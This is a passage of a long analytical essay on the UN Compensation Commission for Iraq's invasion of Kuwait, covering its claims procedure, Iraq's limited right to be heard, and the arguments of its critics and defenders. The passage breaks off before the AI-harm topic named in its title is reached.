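# Iraq's exclusion from the UN Compensation Commission and what a fair compensation body for AI harm would need

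## How the Commission decided claims and where Iraq came in

The UN Security Council set up the United Nations Compensation Commission (the Commission) in 1991 to compensate people, companies and governments for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. It was based in Geneva and closed on 31 December 2022. According to the Commission's own figures, claimants filed about 2.7 million claims with a stated value of $352.5 billion, and about 1.5 million claimants received a total of $52.4 billion. The money came from Iraq, but Iraq was not a party to the proceedings and could not appeal.

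Iraqi troops entered Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove them out early the next year. On 2 March 1991 the Security Council adopted Resolution 686, demanding that Iraq accept liability in principle for the damage. In Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April, the Council repeated that international law made Iraq responsible for what foreign governments, people and companies had lost or suffered as a direct result of the invasion and occupation, including harm to the environment. It also created a fund to pay compensation and a commission to run the fund. Iraq accepted the resolution three days later, under protest. A share of Iraq's oil export revenue was paid into the fund, 30 per cent at first and 3 per cent by the end.

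The Security Council had settled the question of fault before anyone filed a claim, which would have taken up much of an ordinary lawsuit. That left the Commission to decide, for each claim, whether the loss had happened, whether it was a direct result of the invasion, and how much it was worth. In deciding these questions, the Commission reduced the total from the $352.5 billion that claimants asked for to the $52.4 billion that Iraq paid.

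### Three organs and six categories of claim

The Secretary-General set out the Commission's structure in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to Paragraph 19* (1991), and the Security Council adopted that part of his plan unchanged.

The Governing Council headed the Commission and had one representative from each of the fifteen states then on the Security Council. It wrote the rules, decided what kinds of loss counted, and approved the awards. Most decisions needed only nine votes and no member had a veto, though in practice the Governing Council worked by consensus.

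Panels of three commissioners examined the claims, and there were nineteen panels over the life of the Commission. The commissioners were specialists in fields such as law, accountancy, insurance and environmental damage. The Secretary-General nominated them, the Governing Council appointed them, and they served in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their states. The panels recommended awards, and the Governing Council made the final decision.

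The Secretariat registered the claims, checked that they were in order, and did the legal and technical groundwork for the panels. Its staff, led by an Executive Secretary, grew to more than 300.

The Governing Council sorted claims into six categories by who was claiming and how much. The figures below are from *Dispute System Design* (McGovern, 2009). McGovern, an American law professor, advised the Commission on how to process categories A to D.

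| Category | Claimant and loss | Claims filed | Amount claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Individuals who had to leave Kuwait or Iraq | 923,158 | $3.5 billion |
| B | Individuals with a serious injury or a death in the family | 5,734 | $20.1 million |
| C | Individuals with losses up to $100,000 | 1,736,288 | $11.5 billion |
| D | Individuals with losses above $100,000 | 13,864 | $16.5 billion |
| E | Companies | 6,571 | $78.7 billion |
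| E/F | Export guarantees and insurance (overlap of E and F) | 123 | $6.15 billion |
| F | Governments and international organisations | 393 | $236.1 billion |

Category F included a group of 168 environmental claims, labelled F4, which had a panel of their own.

Categories A, B and C, the small individual claims, make up more than 99 per cent of the claims but only a little over 4 per cent of the money, or $15 billion. Categories D, E and F, the large claims, come to about 21,000 claims and $337 billion. Denying Iraq access to the files of small claims therefore affected nearly every claimant but comparatively little of the sum in dispute. Iraq could lose far more if it were denied access to a few thousand company and government files.

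### What the Secretary-General proposed for Iraq

Due process means the protections a person should have when others decide about his rights or his money. De Silva (2014), in *International Conflict Related Environmental Claims*, lists these protections: adequate notice of the allegations and the evidence, a chance to respond and to challenge that evidence, a hearing before an impartial decision-maker, legal counsel, reasons for the decision, and review by an independent body. He treats due process as a matter of degree that depends on how many of these rights a party has and how good they are. De Silva is a lawyer who spent three years at the Commission working on the environmental claims, and his account of how it made its rules is the most detailed one used here.

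In the United Nations report of 2 May 1991, the Secretary-General described the Commission as a "political organ", not a court or arbitral tribunal "before which the parties appear". Its work was mostly fact-finding, which meant examining and checking claims and valuing losses. Its function might be "quasi-judicial" only when it resolved disputed claims. He thought the Commission's political character made it all the more important to protect Iraq by building "some element of due process" into the procedure, and he gave the commissioners the job of providing it.

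In paragraph 26 of the report, the Secretary-General proposed that "Iraq will be informed of all claims" and would have "the right to present its comments to the commissioners" within time limits set by the Governing Council or the panel. This covers two items on de Silva's list, notice and a chance to answer, for every claim. The proposal is less clear on the rest. Being informed of a claim does not necessarily mean seeing the evidence for it, and the Secretary-General did not mention counsel for Iraq, although he did suggest that the Governing Council consider help for countries of limited means. He also proposed a special board of commissioners to deal with disputes where a claimant alleged that a panel had made an error, but no review for errors that Iraq alleged.

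McGovern describes the Commission's procedure as largely inquisitorial, with some adversarial elements. In an inquisitorial procedure, the deciding body investigates for itself. In an adversarial one, the two sides present the case and attack each other's evidence while the judge mostly listens. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague, which had been hearing claims since the early 1980s, was an adversarial arbitration between two states with equal representation, and its judges took cases one by one. Many of the Commission's designers had worked at that tribunal or dealt with it, and they wanted to avoid its slowness.

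An inquisitorial body can hear the respondent without becoming adversarial, as an investigating judge does when he sends the accused the file and reads his reply. The Secretary-General's plan was roughly of this kind, since panels would investigate and Iraq could comment on everything. The choice of an inquisitorial model therefore does not by itself explain why Iraq ended up with so much less opportunity to comment.

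### How the drafters cut Iraq's part down

The UN Security Council first weakened Iraq's proposed right to comment on all claims eighteen days after the report. Section I of the report covered the Commission's structure, and Section II covered the claims procedure, including Iraq's right to comment. *Resolution 692 (1991)*, which passed on 20 May with fourteen votes and an abstention by Cuba, established the Commission "in accordance with section I". It used weaker words for Section II, directing the Governing Council to proceed "taking into account" the recommendations there. The Governing Council therefore only had to consider letting Iraq comment on all claims.

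The Security Council's resolution left Iraq without a guarantee of its rights. De Silva reports that the Council held back Section II largely because the United States and its allies objected. He suspects that it deliberately moved the quarrel over Iraq's rights to a body where no state had a veto. The suspicion is reasonable, but he presents it as an inference, since the members negotiated in private and the public record has no discussion of the point. Another explanation is that the Security Council was partly following the Secretary-General's plan, since he had written that the Governing Council should set the guidelines for the claims procedure.

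The Governing Council then argued about the rules for most of a year. De Silva relies chiefly on a 1995 account by Michael Raboin, a senior official of the Commission, so this is an insider's view. The Secretariat circulated a first full draft on 4 March 1992. For small individual claims, Iraq would get a summary of which governments had filed, the number of claimants, the amount sought and the sampling the Commission would use, and would have 60 days to respond. For large claims, Iraq would learn each claimant's name, the elements of the loss and the amount, would receive the legal briefs and supporting documents "where appropriate", and would have 180 days to comment. The draft already gave Iraq less on small claims than the Secretary-General had proposed, but on large claims Iraq would have had specific details to answer.

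The United States thought the draft gave Iraq too prominent a role. It proposed instead that the Executive Secretary report from time to time on the number of claims and the important legal and factual issues in them, and that claimant governments and international organisations send in their views. Iraq had no right to reply in this first version. Carlos Alzamora, the Peruvian diplomat who was the Commission's first Executive Secretary, then appealed to the members in person not to exclude Iraq from the procedure, and the United States later amended its proposal so that Iraq could also respond to the reports. Some members still thought Iraq's role was too small, while others thought it was too large, arguing that the Security Council had already decided liability and that Iraq would cause delay.

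In March 1992 the members agreed on the general chapters and the treatment of small individual claims, and put off the rest until June. Between the two meetings they reached a consensus against giving Iraq the claim forms, briefs and supporting documents. They also agreed that the reports should conceal the identity of all claimants, including companies and governments. In June the drafters replaced "comments" with "additional information and views" because, in de Silva's reading, "comments" sounded too much like a legal right. On 26 June 1992 the Governing Council adopted the Provisional Rules for Claims Procedure, in which the American idea of a periodic report became Article 16.

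Under Article 16, the Executive Secretary reported periodically on the number and type of claims and the compensation sought, and could include significant legal and factual issues that the claims raised. Iraq could reply with information and views, as could the governments and organisations that had filed claims. Article 32 gave the panels access to Iraq's replies. De Silva gives a 60-day deadline for replies on the small individual claims, but he gives the same figure for the March draft, so the final text may have set a different limit.

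### A small claim from filing to payment

For example, a Sri Lankan domestic worker who fled Kuwait City in August 1990 with what she could carry could file a category A claim for having had to leave. The Governing Council had fixed the sums in advance, between $2,500 and $8,000 depending on whether other family members were involved, so nobody needed to work out what she had lost.

She could not apply to the Commission herself. Her government collected its nationals' claims and filed them together, and for category A it could do so in computerised form. The Provisional Rules required only "simple documentation" from her. Many refugees had left without papers, and a stricter standard would have shut out many genuine claimants. Iraq had no part in this stage or the next, in which the Secretariat registered the claim and checked that it met the formal requirements.

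Iraq's chance to comment came with the Article 16 report, which gave the number of people claiming in this category and the total amount they wanted. Iraq did not receive the woman's name, her form or her evidence. It could therefore write to the Commission about general questions, such as what proof of departure should be enough. It could not point out that this woman had gone home in July, before the invasion, because it had no way of knowing that she existed.

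The Secretariat checked her story by computer. According to McGovern, it compared the claims with arrival and departure records from independent sources to see whether people had been where they said they were. The panel wrote decision rules that went into the programs, and it extrapolated the results to claims it had not matched individually. By October 1996 the Commission had processed some 920,000 category A claims this way. The claims also could not sensibly outnumber the foreigners who had been in Kuwait and Iraq on the day of the invasion, which put a rough limit on error.

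Suppose she had also claimed in category C for furniture, savings and unpaid wages. Amounts in that category varied from person to person, and so did the methods used to assess them: decision trees, matching with similar cases, and statistical models that predicted a plausible range for a loss. Claims above the range got more scrutiny than claims inside it. The Secretariat and the panel did this without asking individual claimants for more evidence. Claimants had no hearing either, but each could at least submit a form and whatever papers they had, while Iraq could submit nothing on any individual claim.

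The panel worked in private and its records were confidential. It sent its recommendations to the Governing Council in batches called instalments. The United Nations Compensation Commission's list of decisions shows the first category A instalment in 1994 and the sixth in 1996. Neither Iraq nor the claimant governments could review a panel's recommendations before the Governing Council decided on them. Iraq could send a delegation to address the Governing Council, and its diplomats in Geneva could talk to members and to the Secretariat. This was more or less lobbying, and Iraq had to do it without access to the file.

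The award was final once the Governing Council approved it. The money went to the woman's government, which passed it on to her. The Commission prioritized small individual claims for payment, another lesson from The Hague, where companies and governments had gone first.

Article 41 of the Provisional Rules allowed for the correction of "computational, clerical, typographical or other errors", and the United Nations Compensation Commission lists 38 reports on such corrections up to June 2007. The words "or other errors" could cover more than miscalculations and clerical mistakes, but the procedure was for correcting awards, and Iraq was badly placed to find errors in claims it had never seen.

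### A large claim from filing to payment

A foreign construction company with a half-finished project in Kuwait and machinery missing from its yard faced a more demanding process. It too filed through its government, but a category E claim needed documents and other evidence "sufficient to demonstrate the circumstances and amount" of the loss. The panel could ask the company for more evidence, and accountants and insurance loss adjusters helped the panel go through the figures. It examined each claim individually because the methods for mass processing did not suit a few thousand very different business losses.

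Iraq again learned of the claim through an Article 16 report. These reports were restricted and varied considerably in length. The United Nations Compensation Commission's *Report in accordance with article 16 of the Provisional Rules* (1998), the twenty-fourth in the series, had 43 pages, while its *Report submitted to the Governing Council in accordance with article 16* (2003), the forty-fourth, had seven. Iraq could do little with such a report. De Silva gives an example from the environmental claims, where Iraq would read that a government had claimed for damage to its desert ecosystem. Iraq could not tell whether the government was Kuwait, Saudi Arabia or Iran, and deserts differ from one area to another. Iraq also could not be sure that the report covered all the important issues, because the Secretariat sometimes wrote it before its lawyers had identified them. Iraq still answered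 many of these reports, and Kuwait and the United States regularly did too.

Members of the Governing Council had wanted panels to decide ordinary large claims on the documents alone, within about six months, and to keep oral hearings for exceptional claims, which might take a year. In the United Nations Compensation Commission's *Decision Concerning Further Procedures for Review of Claims Under Article 38* (1995), the Governing Council let each panel decide whether claims were "unusually large or complex" and needed additional proceedings. A panel that needed still more time could take up to six extra months and only had to inform the Governing Council.

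If the panel treated the construction company's claim as ordinary, Iraq saw only the Article 16 report. If the panel found the claim unusually large or complex, it could send Iraq the claim file and ask for a written response, for which Iraq usually had six months. It could also hold oral proceedings and invite Iraq to speak. Iraq then had most of what a respondent in an arbitration would expect at this stage, but it could not insist on this treatment, which it received because the panel found its views useful.

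Panels seldom invited Iraq to respond. By de Silva's count, thirteen of the fifteen panels that had recommended awards by February 2000 had sent Iraq no claim files, or had sent them only in selected large and complex cases. He also says that Iraq received about two claims in every ten, but that share cannot be worked out from a count of panels alone, so the count is the safer figure. Iraq sent back a written defence whenever it received a file. The only panels that held oral proceedings were those for environmental claims, the oil sector, Kuwaiti government claims and export guarantees. Iraq took part in some hearings and chose to attend others as an observer under protest, sometimes walking out midway.

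Under the 1992 rules, the size of a claim only partly decided how much Iraq could say about it. A panel could hear Iraq on a large claim but did not have to, so two panels with similar claims could reasonably have decided differently. The Governing Council did not set dollar thresholds for sending files to Iraq and for holding oral proceedings until December 2000.

The last steps were the same as for the Sri Lankan worker. The panel recommended an amount and the Governing Council made the final decision, whether the award was a few thousand dollars or several hundred million. The panel's report then became public, without the names of individual claimants or other confidential details. For many large claims, Iraq could first read the panel's reasoning only after it already owed the money.

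## The case that Iraq was condemned without a hearing

Iraq began protesting before the Commission had received any claims. In a letter of 27 May 1991, a week after the Security Council set up the Commission, the Iraqi government objected that the new body would be both Iraq's adversary and "an arbitrator in its affairs". Several lawyers and scholars abroad later made much the same complaint in more detail.

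*Iraqi Reparations and the Security Council* (Graefrath 1995) is the longest argument that Iraq was condemned without a hearing. Graefrath was a German professor who had served on the International Law Commission, the UN body of experts that drafts rules of international law. He quotes extensively from Iraq's letters and from two earlier critics, Hazel Fox and Elyse Garmise. Fox, a British international lawyer, gave a paper on the position of the defendant state at a 1992 International Bar Association conference. Garmise compared the Commission with the reparations regime of the Treaty of Versailles in the *New York University Law Review* the same year.

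Schneider was Iraq's legal counsel, so he wrote *How Fair and Efficient is the United Nations Compensation Commission System?* (1998) with inside knowledge and an obvious interest. *Due Process and the Iraq Sanctions* (2016), by Gordon, a professor of social ethics at Loyola University Chicago, takes much of its detail from Schneider and adds that powerful states kept Iraq out on purpose.

### How far the objection goes

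Graefrath thought the Commission should not have existed. He argued that the Security Council may find that a state has committed aggression and owes reparation, but that the UN Charter gives it no power to assess individual claims or settle disputes about them. As an organ of the Council, the Commission could not have powers the Council lacked, so in his view its awards did not bind Iraq.

The Secretary-General had named Iraq's acceptance of Resolution 687 as the legal basis for its payments. Graefrath answers that Iraq had accepted only its liability. Iraq could hardly have agreed to the Commission's procedure in April 1991, because the Security Council did not create the Commission until six weeks later and the Governing Council then took another year to write the procedure.

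Fox made a narrower argument that is harder to answer. She accepted that the Council might have had the power to set up the Commission and its fund, and she treated Iraq's consent as a possible basis for the procedure, although she thought a separate body should decide the claims. On either basis, she argued, a minimum of natural justice still applied, so a state that agreed to let others assess its debts kept its right to be heard. Both sides must be able to put their case, and the decision-maker must be independent, investigate fully and keep the parties informed.

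Anyone who believes the Security Council acted within its powers can therefore reject much of Graefrath's case, including his conclusion that Iraq did not have to obey the Commission. They would still have to answer Fox's points about notice, evidence and independence.

### Judges who had taken a side in the war

The United States, the United Kingdom and France had permanent seats on the Security Council and therefore on the Governing Council, and all three had fought Iraq. Iraq asked to sit in on the Governing Council as an observer but, according to Graefrath, was refused. No Iraqi served as a commissioner. *Overcoming the 'Logic of Exception'*, Cusato's critique of the Commission's environmental work, contrasts this with arbitration, where each side may appoint an arbitrator.

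Some members also had claims of their own. Cusato lists the United States and the United Kingdom among the countries that shared $8.4 million for helping the Gulf states deal with the environmental damage. The sum is trivial beside a total of $52.4 billion, but a judge would normally step down from a case that required him to approve even a small payment to himself.

Fox doubted that the commissioners were independent enough to make up for Iraq's exclusion, because they had no security of tenure and the Governing Council appointed them for particular tasks. The Council could also raise or lower the amounts they recommended. Graefrath went further and said that the Secretariat prepared the recommendations, since three people could not have read thousands of files in the time allowed.

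The UN Compensation Commission's *Letter Dated 6 August 1996 from the President of the Governing Council* (1996) gives the official view that the Secretary-General chose the candidates for their experience of international litigation and arbitration. Of the first 24 commissioners, 13 came from countries of the South. An American did sit on the first panel for company claims, and an Egyptian sat on the first panel for government claims when Egypt was one of the largest claimants. But nationality alone is weak evidence of bias in a lawyer who serves in a personal capacity, and Fox's point about tenure is stronger.

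The best example for this charge is the Governing Council's Decision 7, which made Iraq liable for losses from military operations "by either side". Three governments that had fought in the war helped write this rule, which made Iraq pay for damage done by their own side. Kuwait Oil Company later claimed about $951 million for putting out the oil wells that were burning when Iraqi troops withdrew, and Iraq replied that allied bombs had started the fires. In the UN Compensation Commission's *Executive Summary of the Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel* (1996), the panel found that Iraqi explosives had caused most of the fires, though allied bombing might have caused some of the damage. It added that Iraq would have to pay in either case because of Decision 7.

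It is reasonable to hold a state that starts an unlawful war liable for the damage that follows, and Cusato reads Iraq's liability in this way. She notes that under this rule claimants did not have to show that Iraqi troops had broken the laws of war. Iraq also could not plead military necessity. An independent court might well have reached the same rule, but it would have let Iraq argue against the rule first.

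This charge is about the Commission's design. Fox's version does not depend on the Security Council having exceeded its powers, though Graefrath's partly does. Graefrath objects to any political organ deciding what one state owes another, so he would have objected even to a Governing Council entirely of neutral countries.

### Claims that Iraq could not see

The periodic Article 16 reports were the only information about claims that Iraq was entitled to receive. According to Graefrath, Iraq had 30 days to respond on the small individual claims and 90 days on the others. By 1994 the Executive Secretary had issued eight reports. They covered claims from 2,113,646 people in 47 countries in the three small categories, totaling about $6.7 billion.

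In its 1993 comments on the fourth report, Iraq wrote that neither that report nor the three before it contained anything it could check, not even the claimants' names and nationalities. It asked how it was supposed to comment on such material. Schneider also complained, and Gordon repeats, that in some cases Iraq had still not heard of a claim years after the claimant had filed it.

Iraq weakened its protest by overstating the law. It maintained that the Security Council had approved the Secretary-General's proposal to inform Iraq of all claims, so the Governing Council was breaking a promise. Graefrath, who agrees with Iraq on nearly everything else, concedes that the Security Council had only told the Governing Council to take the proposal into account. The complaint therefore has to rest on general standards of fairness, as it did for Fox, who said that the element of due process the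 Secretary-General had wanted was "singularly absent" from the rules.

Graefrath also attacks the standard of proof. Someone claiming for departure in category A had to show only that he had left Iraq or Kuwait during the seven months of the occupation and war, not why he had left. Graefrath says a man who crossed the border to go to a birthday party could collect. Charles Brower, an American lawyer with long experience of the Iran-United States tribunal, called this an "irrebuttable presumption" that the invasion had driven the person out. But this criticism also weakens the case for a hearing. If the reason for leaving made no difference, Iraq would have had little to say about most of these files even if it had received them. It could have disputed only the dates or the identity of the claimant.

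Iraq lost much more by not seeing the large claims, where a company's accounts might be wrong in dozens of places. Graefrath writes that many in the Secretariat felt Iraq's exclusion could not last once the Commission reached categories D, E and F. He names nobody and cites no document, but his account fits the Executive Secretary's earlier appeal to the Governing Council not to shut Iraq out.

### The cases in which Iraq could answer

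The rules and the panels were both partly at fault for withholding files from Iraq. The rules did not require a panel to send Iraq a claim file, but each panel that could have asked for Iraq's views and did not is responsible for that choice.

In November 1995, the panel in the oil-well case did invite Iraq to respond to the company's statement of claim and its documents, having classed the claim as unusually large or complex. In 1996 it asked both sides for more material and held four days of oral proceedings in Geneva, from 29 July to 1 August.

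Iraq still had grounds for complaint. The company had filed five volumes of papers and a videotape, which it said were a fraction of the records behind the claim. In mid-July a verification team spent six days in Kuwait examining accounts and invoices that the company had not submitted. Kuwait also sent in a large batch of supporting documents before the hearing. Just before the hearing opened, Iraq asked the panel to postpone it so that Iraq could have more time to prepare a legal defence. The panel refused on the third day. The Iraqi delegation, which had been attending as "observers under protest", did not come back, and the panel later recommended an award of $610 million.

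Iraq had, however, had eight months since the first invitation. Because of the late documents, the panel also allowed only Iraq to make a further written submission after the hearing, due by 2 September. Iraq arguably should have had longer to respond to a claim of nearly a billion dollars, but this panel did not condemn it without a hearing.

Iraq sometimes did not attend. In April 1995 the Commission held a two-day meeting on money that Egyptian workers in Iraq had tried to send home before the war. Egypt said that Iraqi banks had failed to transfer $500 million. MEES's *Iraq Fails To Attend UN Compensation Commission Hearing In Geneva* (1995), a report in an oil-industry weekly, records that no Iraqi delegation appeared. The Commission still let Iraq take part in the case. Its letter shows that by July 1996 Egypt had finished its submission on the merits and Iraq was preparing a reply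 at the panel's request. Iraq also addressed the Governing Council that month, as did Kuwait, Sudan, Yemen and Afghanistan.

Iraq probably boycotted hearings or attended under protest because full participation might have looked like acceptance of a procedure it called illegal. Many governments would have reasoned the same way. Iraq still gave up some of its chances to be heard, so critics should not count these cases among those in which it was denied a hearing. But the boycotts do not justify deciding a far larger number of claims without inviting Iraq to say anything.

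### Closed files and final awards

The panels worked in private on confidential files, and Iraq could read their reasons only after the Governing Council had approved an award. Graefrath knew of no other procedure in which a state could owe money on a claim without ever having learned its details.

The Commission's Executive Secretary, Carlos Alzamora, shared some of the worry about secrecy that Iraq and its lawyers felt. He told the Governing Council in July 1996 that transparency was "a necessary part of the image of fairness and impartiality" of the Commission, especially once it began to pay claimants. He suggested that the Council review its confidentiality rules from time to time. He spoke cautiously, and about how the Commission looked.

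Some of the secrecy clearly served to protect claimants. Graefrath complains that a departure claimant could collect compensation without fearing that Iraq would learn his name, but a refugee from an occupying army, or one with relatives still in Baghdad, might have wanted that protection. This justifies secrecy for individuals. The justification is much weaker for governments and large companies, but the Article 16 reports left out the details of their claims as well.

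Iraq also could not appeal. Schneider, as Gordon summarises him, complained that it could comment only once, on the Secretariat's explanation of its position, and had nowhere to challenge an award. The lack of an appeal is not a strong objection by itself, because parties to international arbitration can rarely appeal on the merits either. They accept this because they want the dispute to end, but they have also helped to choose the arbitrators, read the other side's evidence and argued their case. Iraq had no appeal and, in most cases, no hearing either.

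Graefrath contrasts the Commission with the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. Iran had also accepted an obligation to pay compensation, but it had equal representation on the resulting tribunal and could contest each claim. A state could therefore accept liability without giving up a say in the amount.

The finality of awards and the confidentiality of files were design choices. Critics can object to both without showing that the Security Council exceeded its powers, since a lawful body can still keep too much secret.

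### Who paid for the case

Iraq paid the Commission's running costs through the Compensation Fund. Graefrath puts the Secretariat's spending up to 1993 at $16 million, with more than $10 million a year expected after that. In November 1993 the Iraqi foreign minister protested against these costs.

Graefrath argues that an illegal body cannot bill anyone for its costs. That is true, but it matters only if the Commission was illegal, and this accusation depends more than any other on the limits of the Security Council's powers. His second argument borrows a rule from the Commission's own Governing Council, that claimants could not recover losses they could reasonably have avoided. He says the claimant states could have avoided the cost of the Commission by negotiating a settlement with Iraq. But he does not show that Kuwait and its allies could have got a settlement from Saddam Hussein's government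 in 1991, or how long it would have taken.

The complaint about lawyers' fees is more serious and does not depend on any theory of the UN Charter. Sanctions had cut Iraq off from its main source of foreign money. In 1991 the Security Council offered to let it sell up to $1.6 billion of oil, with the proceeds going into an account controlled by the Secretary-General. Thirty per cent would go to the Compensation Fund and a further share to the costs of UN bodies working in Iraq. The rest could pay for humanitarian supplies approved by the Council's sanctions committee, but not for Iraq's legal defence.

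Iraq refused to sell oil on these terms. In October 1992 the Council responded by ordering states that held the proceeds of earlier Iraqi oil sales to hand them over, with 30 per cent again going to the Compensation Fund. China abstained, arguing that seizing a country's frozen assets affected its sovereignty. These assets funded the Commission for years. By December 1996 claimants had received only $13.4 million, all of it from frozen Iraqi oil money, according to *Iraq*, a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service.

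Iraq's money could thus pay claimants and the staff who examined their claims, while Iraq could not freely use it to pay its own lawyers and accountants. Iraq did have foreign counsel in Schneider, but a lawyer can do only so much with an oil company's accounts unless he can also hire people to check them. In the oil-well case, the accounting firm Touche Ross prepared the claimant's report, and the panel could call on experts at the Compensation Fund's expense.

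The Security Council is more to blame for this than the panels, because it wrote the sanctions and the compensation scheme to work together. A panel in Geneva could send Iraq a file, but it had no authority over the country's frozen money.

From late 1996 Iraq sold oil under the UN's Oil for Food Programme, which let it buy food, medicine and other civilian goods. The Commission received 30 per cent of the proceeds at first and later 25. Gordon argues that the programme barely covered basic needs even at full capacity, so every award came partly at the expense of food rations, electricity and clean water. On her account, ordinary Iraqis had the most at stake, but they had no say in the Commission and very little in their own government. The critics who speak of "Iraq" and its rights usually mean the government, which had started the war.

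### The risk of paying twice

People could also claim against Iraq outside the Commission. The Secretary-General said so in his 1991 report and thought it probable that people would sue Iraq in their own countries' courts. A person who accepted a fixed sum for departure gave up only the right to file other claims with the Commission. Graefrath saw a trap for Iraq, which would have to prove that it had already paid for a loss without knowing whom it had paid.

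Suppose a foreign engineer received an award from the Commission in Geneva for a car and furniture he had left in Kuwait, then sued Iraq in his home country for the same property. Iraq would want to tell the court that it had already paid, but neither the published report nor the Article 16 reports would have named him. Iraq might have to pay again unless the court made him disclose the award or the Commission agreed to confirm it.

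The Commission saw the danger and dealt with part of it. In Decision 13, the Governing Council asked Iraq and other governments to report any lawsuits over losses from the invasion, and said it would deduct what claimants had received elsewhere from their awards. This would work reasonably well when the lawsuit came first, because a court case has a named plaintiff and Iraq could give the name to the Secretariat to check against the claims. It would work less well when the award came first, because Iraq then needed a name that only the Commission and the claimant's government had.

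Panels could also guard against the same loss being claimed twice. The oil-well panel treated Kuwait Oil Company as claiming for Kuwait's whole public oil sector, so neither its parent company nor the Kuwaiti government could bring the same claim again. The panel also moved $237 million of equipment costs into another of the company's claims, where the relevant records were. But its ruling on repeat claims applied only before the Commission and did not bind courts in other countries.

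Graefrath gives two examples of treaties that had avoided the problem. The 1947 peace treaty with Italy declared that its terms covered the Allied countries' claims for war damage, with stated exceptions. A 1992 agreement between the United States and Germany on certain property claims gave each American claimant six months to choose between a share of the settlement and a case in the German courts. The United States then had to give Germany a list of the claimants and their choices. The second example is more damaging to the Commission because the agreement kept individual claims, as the Commission did, and still gave the paying state the names it needed to protect itself.

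Graefrath was writing in 1995, before the Commission had made most of its awards, about the risk of double payment rather than its frequency. That risk came from the design of the system and would have existed even if the Security Council's legal authority had been beyond dispute. In June 2001 Iraq told the Council that the Commission had paid twice in 575 cases.

### Versailles and the case for a lump sum

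Garmise thought the Commission repeated much of what the victors did to Germany after the First World War. In both cases a commission of several nations evaluated the claims and set the payments, and the defeated state had no seat on it. She held that Iraq, like Germany, had been denied "a meaningful role in the claims process". Graefrath added that both times the victors named no total at the start and kept the threat of force in reserve.

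Article 233 of the Treaty of Versailles required the Reparation Commission to give the German government a just opportunity to be heard on the claims. Iraq had no such written right, so on this point it had less protection than Germany, and Garmise could have put her case more strongly. She was less hostile to the Compensation Commission than the phrase "Ghost of Versailles" in her title suggests. She found no specific power in the UN Charter to decide war claims, but thought the United Nations had some justification for taking them on, partly because the International Court of Justice was so slow.

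Graefrath took his alternative from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who had criticised the Versailles reparations and advised on German reparations again during the Second World War. In 1943 Keynes argued that listing and assessing every loss would waste effort, because the claims would far exceed what Germany could pay. He thought the Allies should decide what Germany could afford, agree on each country's percentage, and let each government divide its share among its citizens. Graefrath wanted Iraq and the claimant states to negotiate lump sums on roughly these lines. That would have cost less and limited Iraq's debt. It would also have ended the secrecy about individual files, since there would have been no files.

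But a lump sum would not have given Iraq a hearing on any claim. Iraq could have bargained over the amount but would have had no right to challenge the evidence, and in 1991 it would have been bargaining under an embargo after losing a war. Individual victims would have depended on their governments for a share of the money, and Graefrath admits that the Commission gave them a better chance to pursue their own cases. His proposal respects Iraq's sovereignty, which was his main concern, but it would have done little to make the amount Iraq paid more accurate.

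### Whether powerful states wanted Iraq kept out

Most of these critics describe a bad procedure but say little about why anyone wanted it. Gordon argues that governments chose it. Her article is a reply to the legal scholar Devika Hovell, who gave three reasons for due process: it makes decisions more accurate, respects the people affected, and serves the wider community. Gordon finds that the Commission failed on all three, but she doubts that the Security Council's members needed a better theory of due process. In her view, some of them had economic interests or political aims that an open procedure would have exposed, and the United States in particular wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein.

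Her best evidence comes from the sanctions committee, a different body with the same fifteen member states. It met in private, and only the permanent members regularly received its minutes. The United States used the committee to block child vaccines, antibiotics and cheese-making equipment, arguing that Iraq might turn them into weapons. When the press reported in 2001 that the vaccines had been blocked, US Secretary of State Colin Powell sought a new procedure in which the whole committee would adopt the American list of goods to block, so that outsiders could no longer identify the United States as the country responsible. This is good evidence that the US government knew secrecy protected it from embarrassment.

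Gordon has no evidence this direct about the Commission. She infers that it had the same purpose as the sanctions committee, as well as the same members, from the restrictions that Schneider described and a disputed $15.9 billion award to Kuwait's state oil company. The Commission was also more open than the committee. It published its panels' reasons, though late and with deletions, while the committee did not publish its members' votes.

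The drafting history supports half of her charge. The members of the Governing Council chose to withhold the claim files, so Iraq's exclusion was deliberate. But they said at the time that liability was already settled and that they feared delay. A government might have given those reasons whether it wanted to weaken Saddam Hussein or just to pay a million refugees quickly, so the reasons don't establish the members' motive.

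## The case that the procedure was fair enough for its purpose

Most of the people who defended the Commission's procedure had helped to create or run it. John Crook, a US government lawyer, represented the United States for four years at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal and then helped set up the Commission, where his government filed claims. David Caron, a law professor, sat as a commissioner. Mojtaba Kazazi was secretary to the Governing Council for much of its life and later headed the Commission, and McGovern had been a consultant. Kazazi wrote the preface and Caron the introduction to *War Reparations and the UN Compensation Commission*, a 2015 book of essays edited by Feighery, Gibson and Rajah.

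These men knew how the staff checked claims, which outsiders mostly could not see, but they were also judging their own work. Not everyone who worked at the Commission admired it. De Silva places it somewhere between victor's justice and an impartial court.

### What defeated states used to get

In his 1995 essay *The UNCC and its Critics*, Crook argued that the critics had chosen the wrong standard because Iraq was not entitled to the due process of a court. Traditionally, a state that lost a war paid whatever sum the victors set, and nobody reviewed the individual claims behind it. McGovern, who cites Crook on this history, adds that the sum generally depended on how harshly the victors wanted to punish the loser and how much it could pay. Sharing out the money was usually a political matter too.

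Iraq did well by that standard. Panels of commissioners asked for evidence and added up individual losses, because the designers did not believe anyone could work out an accurate lump sum. If the Security Council had named a figure in April 1991, while Kuwait's oil wells were still burning, it might easily have been larger than $52.4 billion.

Crook's comparison shows that Iraq could have been worse off, but not that the procedure was fair. Earlier victors may have denied the losers a hearing because nobody could stop them. The precedents are also mixed, since even the Treaty of Versailles promised Germany a hearing on the claims.

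A lump sum is also a different kind of decision, because everyone understands it as a political demand and nobody has to pretend that it equals the damage. When a panel finds that a contractor lost $3 million worth of cranes, it makes a factual finding that could be wrong, and Iraq might have the evidence to show that. Defenders cannot easily credit the procedure with measuring real losses and then ask that it be held to the standard for lump sums, which did not measure losses.

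Kazazi (2018), in *United Nations Compensation Commission and Liability for Use of Force*, also argues that the Commission should not be held to the standards of a court, but his reasons are hard to reconcile with Crook's. He calls it "an administrative fact-finding body" and insists that the claims belonged to the people and companies that suffered the losses, although governments generally filed them. International organisations filed for stateless people, and a company could file for itself if its home state refused to.

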